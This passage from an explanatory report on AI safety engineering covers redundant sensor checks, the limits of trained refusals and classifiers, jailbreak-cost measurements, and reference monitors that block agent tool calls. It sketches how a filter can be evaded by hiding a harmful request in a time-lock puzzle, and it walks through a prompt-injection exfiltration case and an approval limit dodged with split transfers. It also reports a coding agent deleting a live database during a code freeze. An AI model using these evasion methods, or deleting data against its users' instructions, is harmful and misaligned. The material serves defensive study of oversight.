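TS 22440 isn't out either. Flehmig and colleagues described it as still under development in their 2026 paper. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 contains the requirements, for use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry at DIN, the German standards body. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Anyone who builds a class II safety function today has the guidance in TR 5469 but no finished requirements to certify the function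 against.

### What regulators and carmakers look for

Nuclear regulators have so far published mostly principles rather than detailed rules. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) set out its strategic approach to AI in April 2024. That September, ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts issued a joint paper on what developers should consider when building AI for nuclear use.

The recommendations in Adelard's report to ONR are not ONR requirements. The report advises analysts to start with the whole system, including the people who operate it, and only then examine the AI component. This order matters because a neural network has no complete specification, so an analyst who starts with the network has little to compare its behaviour with. At plant level, an analyst can still ask what would happen if the network gave the worst possible output, and whether something else would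 prevent an accident.

Adelard also assumes in most of its analysis that training ends before the system is used. Letting a system keep learning would require evidence that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Relying on human supervision instead would also be difficult, because operators would have to notice when the AI is going wrong and diagnose the problem in time.

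For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers the evidence a manufacturer needs to argue that the system as a whole is safe. A high score on a set of test images would be part of that evidence, but the manufacturer would still have to explain why the images represent the roads where the car will drive and what happens when the network is wrong.

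### Making a learned check fail differently

If both the main system and the check need machine learning, designers can try to give them different weaknesses. ISO/IEC suggest varying the sensors, the training data, the rules for labelling it, the way engineers formulate the problem, the development teams and the hardware. Each of these differences protects against different mistakes, so varying one doesn't replace varying the others.

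Combining different types of sensors helps when the physical signal is poor. A camera depends on light from its surroundings, while radar and lidar emit their own signals and work in the dark. Fog interferes with cameras and lidar but much less with radar, so in fog a camera is better paired with radar than with lidar.

A second sensor is little help if both networks were trained on the same wrong labels. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers often use another AI system to label training sets because the sets are so large. Two companies that use the same labelling system could produce networks that fail to detect the same unusual pedestrians, even if the companies share no staff or images.

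Giving the check a different problem to solve may help more. The main network has to identify each object, and even work out where a pedestrian is looking, to predict how it will move. The check could just decide whether the space ahead is empty and draw a generous box around anything in it. Somebody in an unusual costume may confuse the main network but still takes up space. The check's task seems easier to get right, although Bloomfield and Rushby caution that this would be difficult to prove.

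ISO/IEC are too optimistic to describe independently trained networks as unlikely to be wrong on the same cases. The experiments discussed earlier, with separately written programs and with language models, found many more shared errors than would be expected if the errors were independent. A second network trained on the first one's outputs, another technique in TR 5469, is even less likely to be independent, because it can learn the first one's mistakes.

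Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors, both would miss about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times as often. To establish the lower rate with 95% confidence from testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 300 million representative encounters without a joint miss.

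Measurements are therefore scarce where they are most needed. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members, but know of no feasible way to validate that the members fail independently. Some situations are hard for any system. They doubt, for example, that any test set would have included the pedestrian who was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi. TR 5469 proposes simulation as evidence that redundant networks have no common failures, but simulation would also miss such an event unless somebody thought to include it.

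Designers also have to decide what the car does when two sensors disagree. Braking whenever either one reports an obstacle combines their false alarms, while braking only when both do combines their misses. Merging the readings into one picture avoids this choice but can introduce new errors, as in the 2018 Uber crash, where the car failed to track the victim despite having cameras, radar and lidar.

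A more principled way to merge sensor readings is to use the existing picture to predict what each sensor should detect next. A large difference between prediction and reading means the picture may be wrong. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the car can infer that something it hasn't detected, such as a white truck against a bright sky, is blocking the view, and can slow down. Bloomfield and Rushby think this design could justify modest confidence, enough to reduce the demands on a conventional emergency brake but not enough to replace it.

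Another kind of monitor watches the network's input and raises an alarm when a scene looks unlike the training data. It does not have to determine for itself whether a pedestrian is present. However, ISO/IEC warn that simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and that a network's own confidence is unreliable because classifiers are often confident when wrong.

Because testing can't settle these questions before a car goes on sale, manufacturers need to keep measuring afterwards. They can count breaches of a stricter limit than the one that prevents accidents, such as a rule that the car stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car breaks the rule more often than others of its type, it may have a dirty or faulty sensor. If the whole fleet breaks it more often than predicted in the safety argument, the design or the argument has a flaw, and the manufacturer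 may find out before anyone is hurt. The count depends on accurate distance measurements, so a car that never detects a pedestrian won't record a breach.

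## What training, prompts and classifiers can guarantee

A guard on a self-driving car can measure the distance to an object without recognising it, but no instrument measures whether a paragraph would help somebody make a weapon. Most limits on what a language model may write are therefore learned guardrails: refusals that developers train into the model, instructions in its prompt, or classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Learned guardrails can make harmful answers rare and attacks harder, and developers can measure both effects, but they can't guarantee that any particular harmful request will fail.

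The word "guardrail" suggests a stronger guarantee than training, prompts and classifiers can give. *New white paper* (University of York, 2024) asked whether the idea was over-simplistic and looked to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. The doubt is justified, because a roadside guardrail holds back a car in the same way whoever is driving. Trained refusals, prompt instructions and classifiers prevent harm only when the model or the classifier interprets the situation correctly, and an attacker can try to cause a misinterpretation.

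### Where each limit sits

| Guardrail | Where the limit sits | What reads it | What can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | In the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | The model itself, as it produces each word | The wording of the request, or further training |
| Instruction in the prompt | In the text the model is working on | The same model | Other text in the conversation, or loss of the instruction |
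| Classifier | In a second model's weights, plus a threshold that the operator sets | The second model | The wording of the request or reply, a new threshold, or retraining |

Developers train a model to refuse by having people or other models compare possible answers, then adjusting the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. A rule against weapons advice isn't stored in any single place in the weights, so nobody can look it up or prove that the model follows it. Ramnauth and colleagues call the resulting guarantee statistical, because the training examples are a sparse sample of the conversations people might have. The model may also retain the dangerous knowledge. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which one common training method taught a model to avoid toxic material without removing what the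 model had learned about it.

Trained refusals may add little protection against a determined attacker. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested models on prompts sampled from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and trained refusals lowered this only to about 14%. The red-teamers wrote these prompts to get past safeguards, so the experiment doesn't measure how well refusals handle a plain harmful request.

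An instruction in a prompt is easier to write and change, but it only influences the model before the model starts writing and cannot stop output that departs from it. Ramnauth and colleagues add that small changes in phrasing or order can produce quite different responses. Summer Yue's instruction to the email agent apparently failed because it had dropped out of the agent's text. Repeating an instruction may not be enough either. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes a coding assistant from the software company Replit that reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user had reportedly repeated commands 11 times in capital letters. Navneet and Chandra also blame the people who gave an experimental tool direct access to the live system. Without that access, the deletion would have failed however the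 model treated the instructions.

A classifier is more separate from the model, so it can block a reply after the model's own refusal has failed, and the operator can update it without retraining the model. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, a classifier that read the incoming prompts lowered the share of successful attacks from 14% to 2%, and a second one that read the replies lowered it to 0.5%. But a classifier covers only the categories its developers defined and the kinds of examples they collected, so it may miss subtle harm or harm in less common languages. It fails closed only if the ordinary program around it withholds the reply when no verdict arrives. People who run a downloaded copy of a model can also leave the classifier out.

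Developers can guarantee that a model's text stays within a limit if the limit concerns only the text's form. A program can restrict the model's choice of each next word so that the output always follows a fixed format, such as that of a valid database record. This doesn't guarantee that the content is right, and a correctly formatted prescription record can still contain the wrong dose.

### What a clean test record shows

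Suppose a developer sends a guarded model 3,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from those it will face in use, and the model answers none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^3,000

With p at 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, n independent trials without a failure support a claim, at the same confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. For example, 300 million encounters with pedestrians without a miss would support a claim that the system misses at most about one pedestrian in 100 million.

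A failure rate of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 failures a day if the system received a million harmful requests daily, or ten if it received a million requests and only one in 100 was harmful. The developer would need 3 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a million. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The trials also have to be independent. If a developer makes 3,000 test requests by rewording 30 questions, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would, and 30 trials without a failure only put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. The evidence goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model, the prompt or the classifier.

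The bound, like any failure rate estimated from random tests, doesn't hold against an attacker who chooses the requests. Suppose one attack prompt in 1,000 succeeds. By the same arithmetic the developer used, an attacker who tries 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each attempt. Once a prompt works, the attacker can reuse it or publish it.

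The 0.5% failure rate that Sharma and colleagues measured would fall within the range for SIL 2 if it were treated as a probability of failure on demand. Unlike the pressure in a tank, however, an attacker can search for inputs that the safeguard will miss. Even an attacker whose prompts were no better than the sampled ones would have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer within about 600 attempts.

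### Why no fast filter can protect every model

Ball and colleagues proved that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, filters can't close this gap for some models.

In their setting, a filter reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to an untrusted language model. The filter's developers may send the model prompts and observe its responses while building the filter, but the finished filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The filter must be much faster than the model. It must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, since a filter that blocked everything would be safe but useless. The setting also requires that there be a great many possible innocent prompts.

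The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message. The sender can lock it quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computing time, however many computers share the work. The original version, from 1996, uses repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by n, and repeating this for a total of t rounds. Here is a toy example with n = 77, a starting number of 2 and t = 10.

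- Somebody who knows only these numbers has to do all the squarings in turn: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The answer is 16.
- The maker of the puzzle also knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. The maker divides 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16.

Real puzzles use prime numbers hundreds of digits long and far more squarings. Nobody has proved that outsiders have no shortcut, so this is an assumption. Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from other problems, including one that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly.

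The proof then goes as follows:

1. Whoever writes innocent prompts chooses the words partly at random, so there is a string of random bits behind each prompt. Ball and colleagues designed a way of choosing words that lets somebody who knows the procedure work back from the prompt to the bits.
2. An attacker follows the same procedure, but replaces the random bits with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Until somebody solves the puzzle, these bits look random, and so the prompt looks innocent.
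3. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it still blocked the attacker's prompts noticeably more often than innocent ones, it would be telling the disguised bits from random bits, which the assumption rules out.

A filter that passes nearly all innocent prompts must therefore pass nearly all of the attacker's. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, this holds even for filters with more computing power than the model.

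Filters that read the model's answers have more information to work with. Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for these filters, but it matters only where harm is hard to recognise in the text, since an output filter is otherwise easy to build. Their example of such harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

The main objection is that the model in the proof is contrived, because somebody would have to design it to look for hidden puzzles in its prompts. The theorem shows that such models exist, but doesn't predict how often a filter on an ordinary model will fail. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting what had once seemed a purely theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. I would instead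 emphasize that the theorem matters most when nobody trusts the model's developer, or when the model itself might respond to hidden messages, and that it is weaker evidence about a company's filter on its own model.

The theorem also leaves several kinds of protection open:

- In the basic version, a filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle too, although developers would then need a reason to trust the filter.
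- A monitor inside the model might detect the harmful request after the model has decrypted it.
- A system that accepts only a short list of fixed prompts leaves no room to hide a puzzle.
- A fixed limit on actions, such as a cap on payments, holds whatever the prompt meant.

### What an attack costs

Tests can't rule out a successful attack, so testers increasingly measure how much effort it takes to find one. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a subject area.

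*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports an independent test of four leading models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with the same tools.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all areas tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
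| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Even $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group. But the gap between the models is large, and FAR.AI found that every weakness involved a known class of attack for which defences already exist.

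Government tests also show that safeguards started out weak and have improved. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later model. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time needed rose from minutes to several hours, and every system tested remained vulnerable.

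A good result in one area may not carry over to another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described a model that took testers about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributed improvements in jailbreak resistance to developers' effort and investment rather than to the models' growing capability. If that is right, a more capable model won't be better protected unless its developer invests in safeguards.

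### False refusals and running costs

A classifier that blocks everything will block every attack, so the share of attacks a classifier blocks means little without its rate of false refusals. Sharma and colleagues report that an improved version of their system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, which would be about 17,400 requests per million.

Later versions refuse far less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight test questions. The paper counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

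| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals per million ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
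| A probe inside the model that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

The probe in the last row is a simple formula that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. It needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. In a month of Anthropic's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on to the classifier. The refusal figures in the table include correct refusals, so they are an upper limit on false refusals. False refusals may be more common for some kinds of request, since in an earlier test a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

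The drop in cost is clearer than the gain in security. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with a more than one in ten chance of finding at most one. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers along the way. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the last system, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions in the required detail. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the third system either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

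The table doesn't show that the probe is less independent of the model than an external classifier is. The probe relies on the model's internal activations, so a change to the model can disrupt it, and developers have to retrain it for each new model. But the errors of the probe and the external classifier overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, which made the pair more accurate. A check can therefore be less separate from the model and still add more to the other checks. The theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't cover the probe, because it applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internals.

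### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it could improve its classifiers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the pause and proposes legislation to slow AI development. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as keeping safety measures in step with the pace of development.

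This can make sense even if the classifiers have not become worse. The expected harm depends on how many people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack can do. If a new model's advice could do ten times as much damage, its classifier has to let through a tenth as many attacks to keep the expected harm the same.

Withholding a model is also a more dependable limit than a classifier, because outsiders can't jailbreak a model without access to it. But this limit is not independent of Anthropic, which set the standard, judged that its classifiers fell short, and will decide when they meet it. Johnson reports that outside evaluators now have "employee-like access" to the company's models, which at least lets other people examine the evidence.

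### When a learned judge is the only instrument

Learned guardrails are still needed. A fixed list of forbidden words blocks a history student's question about nerve gas but misses a dangerous request that uses none of those words. Telling the two apart requires some grasp of meaning, and at millions of requests a day, only a learned model can supply it. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement of narrow limits. For harmful advice, there are few narrow limits to enforce.

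Several imperfect layers can also make an attack harder, even though their errors are correlated, because the attacker needs one method that gets past the refusals, the probe and the classifier all at once. Each failed attempt takes time and, on a company's own servers, leaves a record. FAR.AI describes the result as a race between the attacker's patience and the security staff's chance of noticing. Layers therefore protect more if somebody reviews the flagged attempts and closes the accounts behind them. An attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying unobserved.

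The protection also depends on which other models an attacker can use. An attacker who gives up on a model that costs more than $14,000 to break can turn to one that costs $58. For a danger such as help with a biological weapon, the public is only as safe as the least protected model that can provide that help and is within the attacker's reach. One company's investment in classifiers therefore protects its own service far better than it protects everyone else.

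## Rule checks between an AI agent and its tools

There are few precise limits to enforce on what a language model writes. An AI agent that uses tools is easier to constrain, because each of its actions is a command with a name and definite arguments, such as a payment of 499 euros to a particular account. An ordinary program can compare those arguments with a rule and refuse the command without understanding the reason for the payment. This check can guarantee that certain actions never happen, whatever the model outputs, but only if those actions pass through it and the rule is right.

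### The reference monitor

The idea goes back to the time when computers began to serve many users at once, not all of whom could be trusted with the others' data. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, is the standard source for the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. It has to meet three requirements:

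- Every relevant access passes through it.
- The programs it governs cannot tamper with it.
- It is small and simple enough for people to verify that it is correct.

The Therac-25's turntable check failed the first two, because the software sometimes skipped it and it relied on variables that the treatment program wrote.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three requirements to defences for AI agents. A rule in the prompt meets none of them, because the model may ignore it, other text may override it and nobody can verify that the model will comply. A check outside the model can meet all three. In Summer Yue's case, the mail software could have held each deletion until Yue pressed a button, and compaction could not have removed that rule.

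### One tool call, step by step

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a modern reference monitor called FORGE. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email to an outside address. FORGE then does the following:

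1. It intercepts the call and holds it before the email leaves.
2. It extracts the facts that the rules need. These include the type of action and its arguments, the identity of whoever the agent is acting for, and the earlier events that may have influenced the action. Here, the facts are that the email goes outside the company, that the vendor's document is untrusted and that the internal file is sensitive.
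3. It evaluates the rules. One of them refuses any action that sends data outside, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data.
4. It refuses the call and tells the agent why. If the rules had allowed the call, FORGE would have released it to the mail software.

A refusal overrides a permission when the rules produce both. When they produce neither, FORGE applies a default chosen by the operator, so the monitor blocks unforeseen actions only if that default is to refuse.

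FORGE keeps a graph of which events came before which others, and passes labels along it. If a message depends on an untrusted document, FORGE labels the message untrusted, along with anything that depends on it. This works without detecting the hidden instruction or determining whether the agent followed it. FORGE treats everything in the model's context as something that may have influenced its next output, which is cautious because the model may have ignored most of it.

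The rules are in Datalog, a simple logical language in which every evaluation ends with a definite answer. In one set of tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching

A monitor sees what an agent has done so far and what it wants to do next. It doesn't see the future, or what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what follows from this. A monitor that watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violations show up in a finite history. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the policy, there must be some number of steps i such that

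σ[..i], the first i steps of σ, already breaks it, and no continuation can repair the breach.

The table applies this to some policies that the owner of an agent might want.

| Policy | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finance team's agent may open payroll files | Yes | The violation is complete when another agent tries to open one |
| The agent sends no messages after it has read a file | Yes | The monitor has to remember only whether a read has occurred |
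| Secrets have no influence on anything outsiders can see | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have done if the secrets had been different |
| Every customer eventually gets a reply | No | However long a customer has waited, a reply could still come |
| Every customer gets a reply within a day | Yes | The violation is visible when the day ends |

Schneider's monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them, because they can only refuse actions. Such a monitor can detect that a customer has waited a whole day for a reply, but it cannot send one. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce some policies that Schneider's cannot.

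The third row matters most for AI agents, because leaks are one of the main things their owners want to prevent. Suppose an agent that has read a confidential file tells an outsider, "Let's meet on Tuesday." This leaks something if the agent would have said Wednesday had the file been different, and nothing otherwise. A monitor observes only the run in which the agent said Tuesday, so it can't tell from that run whether the message leaked anything.

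A monitor can enforce a stricter policy that blocks the leak along with many harmless messages, as FORGE's rule about outside emails does. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in an agent's tasks. They started with a defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt. Adding FORGE's rules about where data came from lowered the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy based on conventional information-flow control, agents completed only 33.2%.

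Schneider's analysis also implies that several monitors watching the same agent together enforce all of their rules, because refusing more actions can never break a safety property. Monitors that only refuse actions can't conflict the way the aircraft backups discussed earlier could, where a turn away from a hill might take the aircraft into a no-fly zone. However, the monitors may together refuse so many actions that the agent can't do anything useful.

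### Twenty transfers of 499

Suppose a payment service refuses any transfer above 500 euros unless a person has approved it. This rule is easy to verify, but an agent can still move 9,980 euros without approval by making twenty transfers of 499. It might do this without trying to evade the rule, for example by paying twenty invoices that a fraudster sent or repeating a payment because the confirmation never arrived.

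The rule fails because it considers each transfer separately. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that an agent may look harmless at every step while its steps add up to something unacceptable. The service therefore needs a memory. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, define a budget clause that permits the next action only if

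cost of this action + total cost of all earlier permitted actions ≤ budget.

With a budget of 2,000 euros for unapproved transfers, the service permits four transfers of 499 euros, which total 1,996, and refuses a fifth, which would bring the total to 2,495. The budget limit is still a safety property, because a violation would be visible in the history of five transfers. Basin and colleagues (2012) likewise include access rules that depend on history among the policies a monitor can enforce.

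The details of the memory matter as much as the formula:

- If the total returns to zero every midnight, the agent can move 1,996 a day, and reaches 9,980 on the fifth day.
- If each agent has its own total, five agents can move 9,980 on the first day.
- If the service checks two transfers at the same moment, both may see a total of 1,497 and pass, which takes the real total to 2,495. The service has to check a transfer and update the total in a single step.

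A limit on amounts also doesn't stop a payment of 499 to the wrong person. Koch describes a purchasing agent whose rules let it order only from approved vendors and require a person to approve purchases above 5,000 euros. The vendor list prevents some of these payments, but the agent can still pay the wrong vendor on the list.

Approval can also go wrong if the action changes after a person has seen it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties each approval to the exact final action, including the amount and the recipient, so that a change to either requires a new decision. Each approval works only once. In each of 100 trials, the prototype received 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval, and exactly one succeeded. This establishes that the payment is the one somebody approved, but Wu and colleagues note that the person may have misunderstood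 it or relied on a forged invoice.

Some of these gaps arise because the monitor observes too little. Suppose two invoices for 499 euros arrive from the same approved vendor, one for goods that the company received and one for goods that never existed. If the payment service receives only the payee and the amount, it cannot tell the payments apart and has to permit both or refuse both. Alglave and Cousot (2026) prove in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* that, in general, a check can accept every acceptable case and refuse every other only if all the cases it cannot tell apart call for the same decision. No rule that uses only the payee and the amount can distinguish the two invoices, so the service needs another fact, such as a delivery record, which it should get directly from the warehouse and not through the agent.

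### A proof that holds for any model

David and colleagues proved that a monitor can keep an agent within a set of rules, which they call a contract, without assuming anything about the agent's behaviour. Their example is an agent that a security firm uses to look for weaknesses in a client's website. The contract allows the agent to make at most 10,000 requests, all of which must be to read pages on the client's own sites. The agent may send reports only to the firm's own dashboard.

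Let P be any finite sequence of actions that the agent might propose, C the contract, and Run_C(P) the actions that remain after the monitor has refused the others. The theorem is that

Run_C(P) satisfies C, for every P.

The proof works like the one for runtime assurance. An empty history breaks no rule, a refusal leaves the history unchanged, and the monitor permits an action only after checking it against everything that came before. No backup controller is necessary, because refusing an email or payment usually leaves things as they were. The theorem holds even if a malicious page takes over the agent and tells it to send its findings to an address outside the contract, because the monitor refuses that action. David and colleagues checked the main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

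Lean verified the mathematics but not any particular installation. For the theorem to apply, the system must describe every relevant effect correctly, send the description to the monitor before the effect occurs, and let nothing proceed after a refusal. The proof assumes Anderson's first requirement, known as complete mediation. FORGE's guarantee also depends on complete mediation, and on a second assumption that Palumbo and colleagues call faithful observation, which means that the facts given to the rules are true.

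The monitor's position affects both assumptions. The contract for the website test permits requests that read a page but not ones that submit data to it. A monitor deep in the operating system catches all network traffic, but it can't distinguish the two kinds of request when the traffic is encrypted. The monitor therefore has to examine requests before they are encrypted, and engineers then have to ensure that no traffic bypasses it.

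Vetting tools in advance cannot fully replace a monitor, because no method can determine for every possible tool whether it is safe. For example, a tool might run another program and attempt a forbidden action if that program finishes. The tool is safe only if the program never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will finish. Checking each action as it comes up avoids this problem because the monitor only has to determine whether that action breaks a rule.

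The theorem covers only what the descriptions include. If the monitor records only a message's destination and length, it can't distinguish two messages that match in both, even if one contains a secret. The monitor also can't enforce a rule about the agent's intentions, since a malicious agent and a mistaken one may propose the same action.

### When the facts are uncertain

The proofs treat each fact as either true or false, but some facts can come only from a learned classifier. For example, a rule against sending confidential material outside the company needs a classifier to judge what is confidential. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can make mistakes by rounding such judgements to true or false too early.

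Suppose an agent is about to send a text based on two messages, and a classifier gives a 45% chance that the first is confidential and a 25% chance that the second is. A monitor that treats anything below 50% as harmless would clear both messages and release the text. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two judgements are independent, and could be as high as 45 + 25 = 70% if they are not. The monitor built by Solko-Breslin and colleagues compares the worst case over all possible correlations with the limit, so it would block the text. This avoids the assumption of independence that failed in the experiments with separately written programs.

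The result is a limit on the probability of a violation, not a guarantee that none will occur. The limit also depends on accurate error rates for the classifier, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't influence those errors. But an outsider who writes the text the classifier reads may well be able to influence them. Rules based on exact facts, such as a payment's amount, don't have this weakness, so it makes sense to use them wherever possible.

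### How many requirements rules can cover

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 requirements on three kinds of agent and found that fixed programs, which they call symbolic guardrails, could enforce 93 of them (74%). The table also shows the results when GPT-5 ran each agent, first with the requirements only in its prompt and then with the rule checks added.

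| Agent | Requirements that rules could enforce | Tasks in which the agent broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with rule checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Most of the rules were simple. The commonest kind checks a command's arguments before the command runs, for example that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. This alone covered 81% of the enforceable requirements for the airline, 65% for the car and 47% for the medical assistant. Three other simple methods brought the total to 95%:

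- rejecting output that doesn't fit a fixed format;
- having the program, not the model, ask the user for confirmation; and
- showing the user a standard message in place of one the model wrote.

Only five requirements, all of them medical, needed rules about the order of commands or the movement of data.

The other 33 requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented information, the order in which the agent asks its questions, and common sense. One told the airline's agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A program can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. Hong and colleagues suggest that it could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but that would be a different rule and would annoy customers. Koch's test divides requirements in a similar way. A requirement suits a rule check if the facts are available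 before the action, the rule is crisp, and applying it takes little judgement. For example, an approved list of vendors passes this test, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not.

The 74% applies to agents with a narrow job whose owners have written down what they may do. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, and 61% had no stated requirements. Only five had precise rules that applied across tasks, and all five were for specialised agents. The study took two of its three sets of requirements from these five. The third set was medical, and a language model wrote most of it because no suitable set existed. The share would probably be much lower for a general assistant that can run any command on a computer, since nobody can list in advance everything it should not do.

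With the rule checks in place, the agents broke none of the enforceable rules, but this was guaranteed because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. The task completion figures are more informative. All three agents completed more of their tasks with the checks, even though some of their actions were refused. The improvement for the airline could easily be chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal that names the broken rule gives the agent a chance to try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

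Newer models show the same pattern. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on customer service tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. The heavy losses on AgentDojo came from rules about what might have influenced an email, and such rules have to be overcautious. Rules about a command's own arguments can be exact, so they rarely block legitimate work.

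### A check protects only the route it covers

These experiments gave each agent a short list of tools and put checks around all of them. Agents that work on a programmer's computer can act in many more ways. Li and colleagues compared such agents to operating systems, which also manage files, programs and network connections for others. They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in AI agents.

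| Finding | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Carried over essentially intact | 11 |
| Present, but protection depends on the model or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Present, but works differently | 14 |
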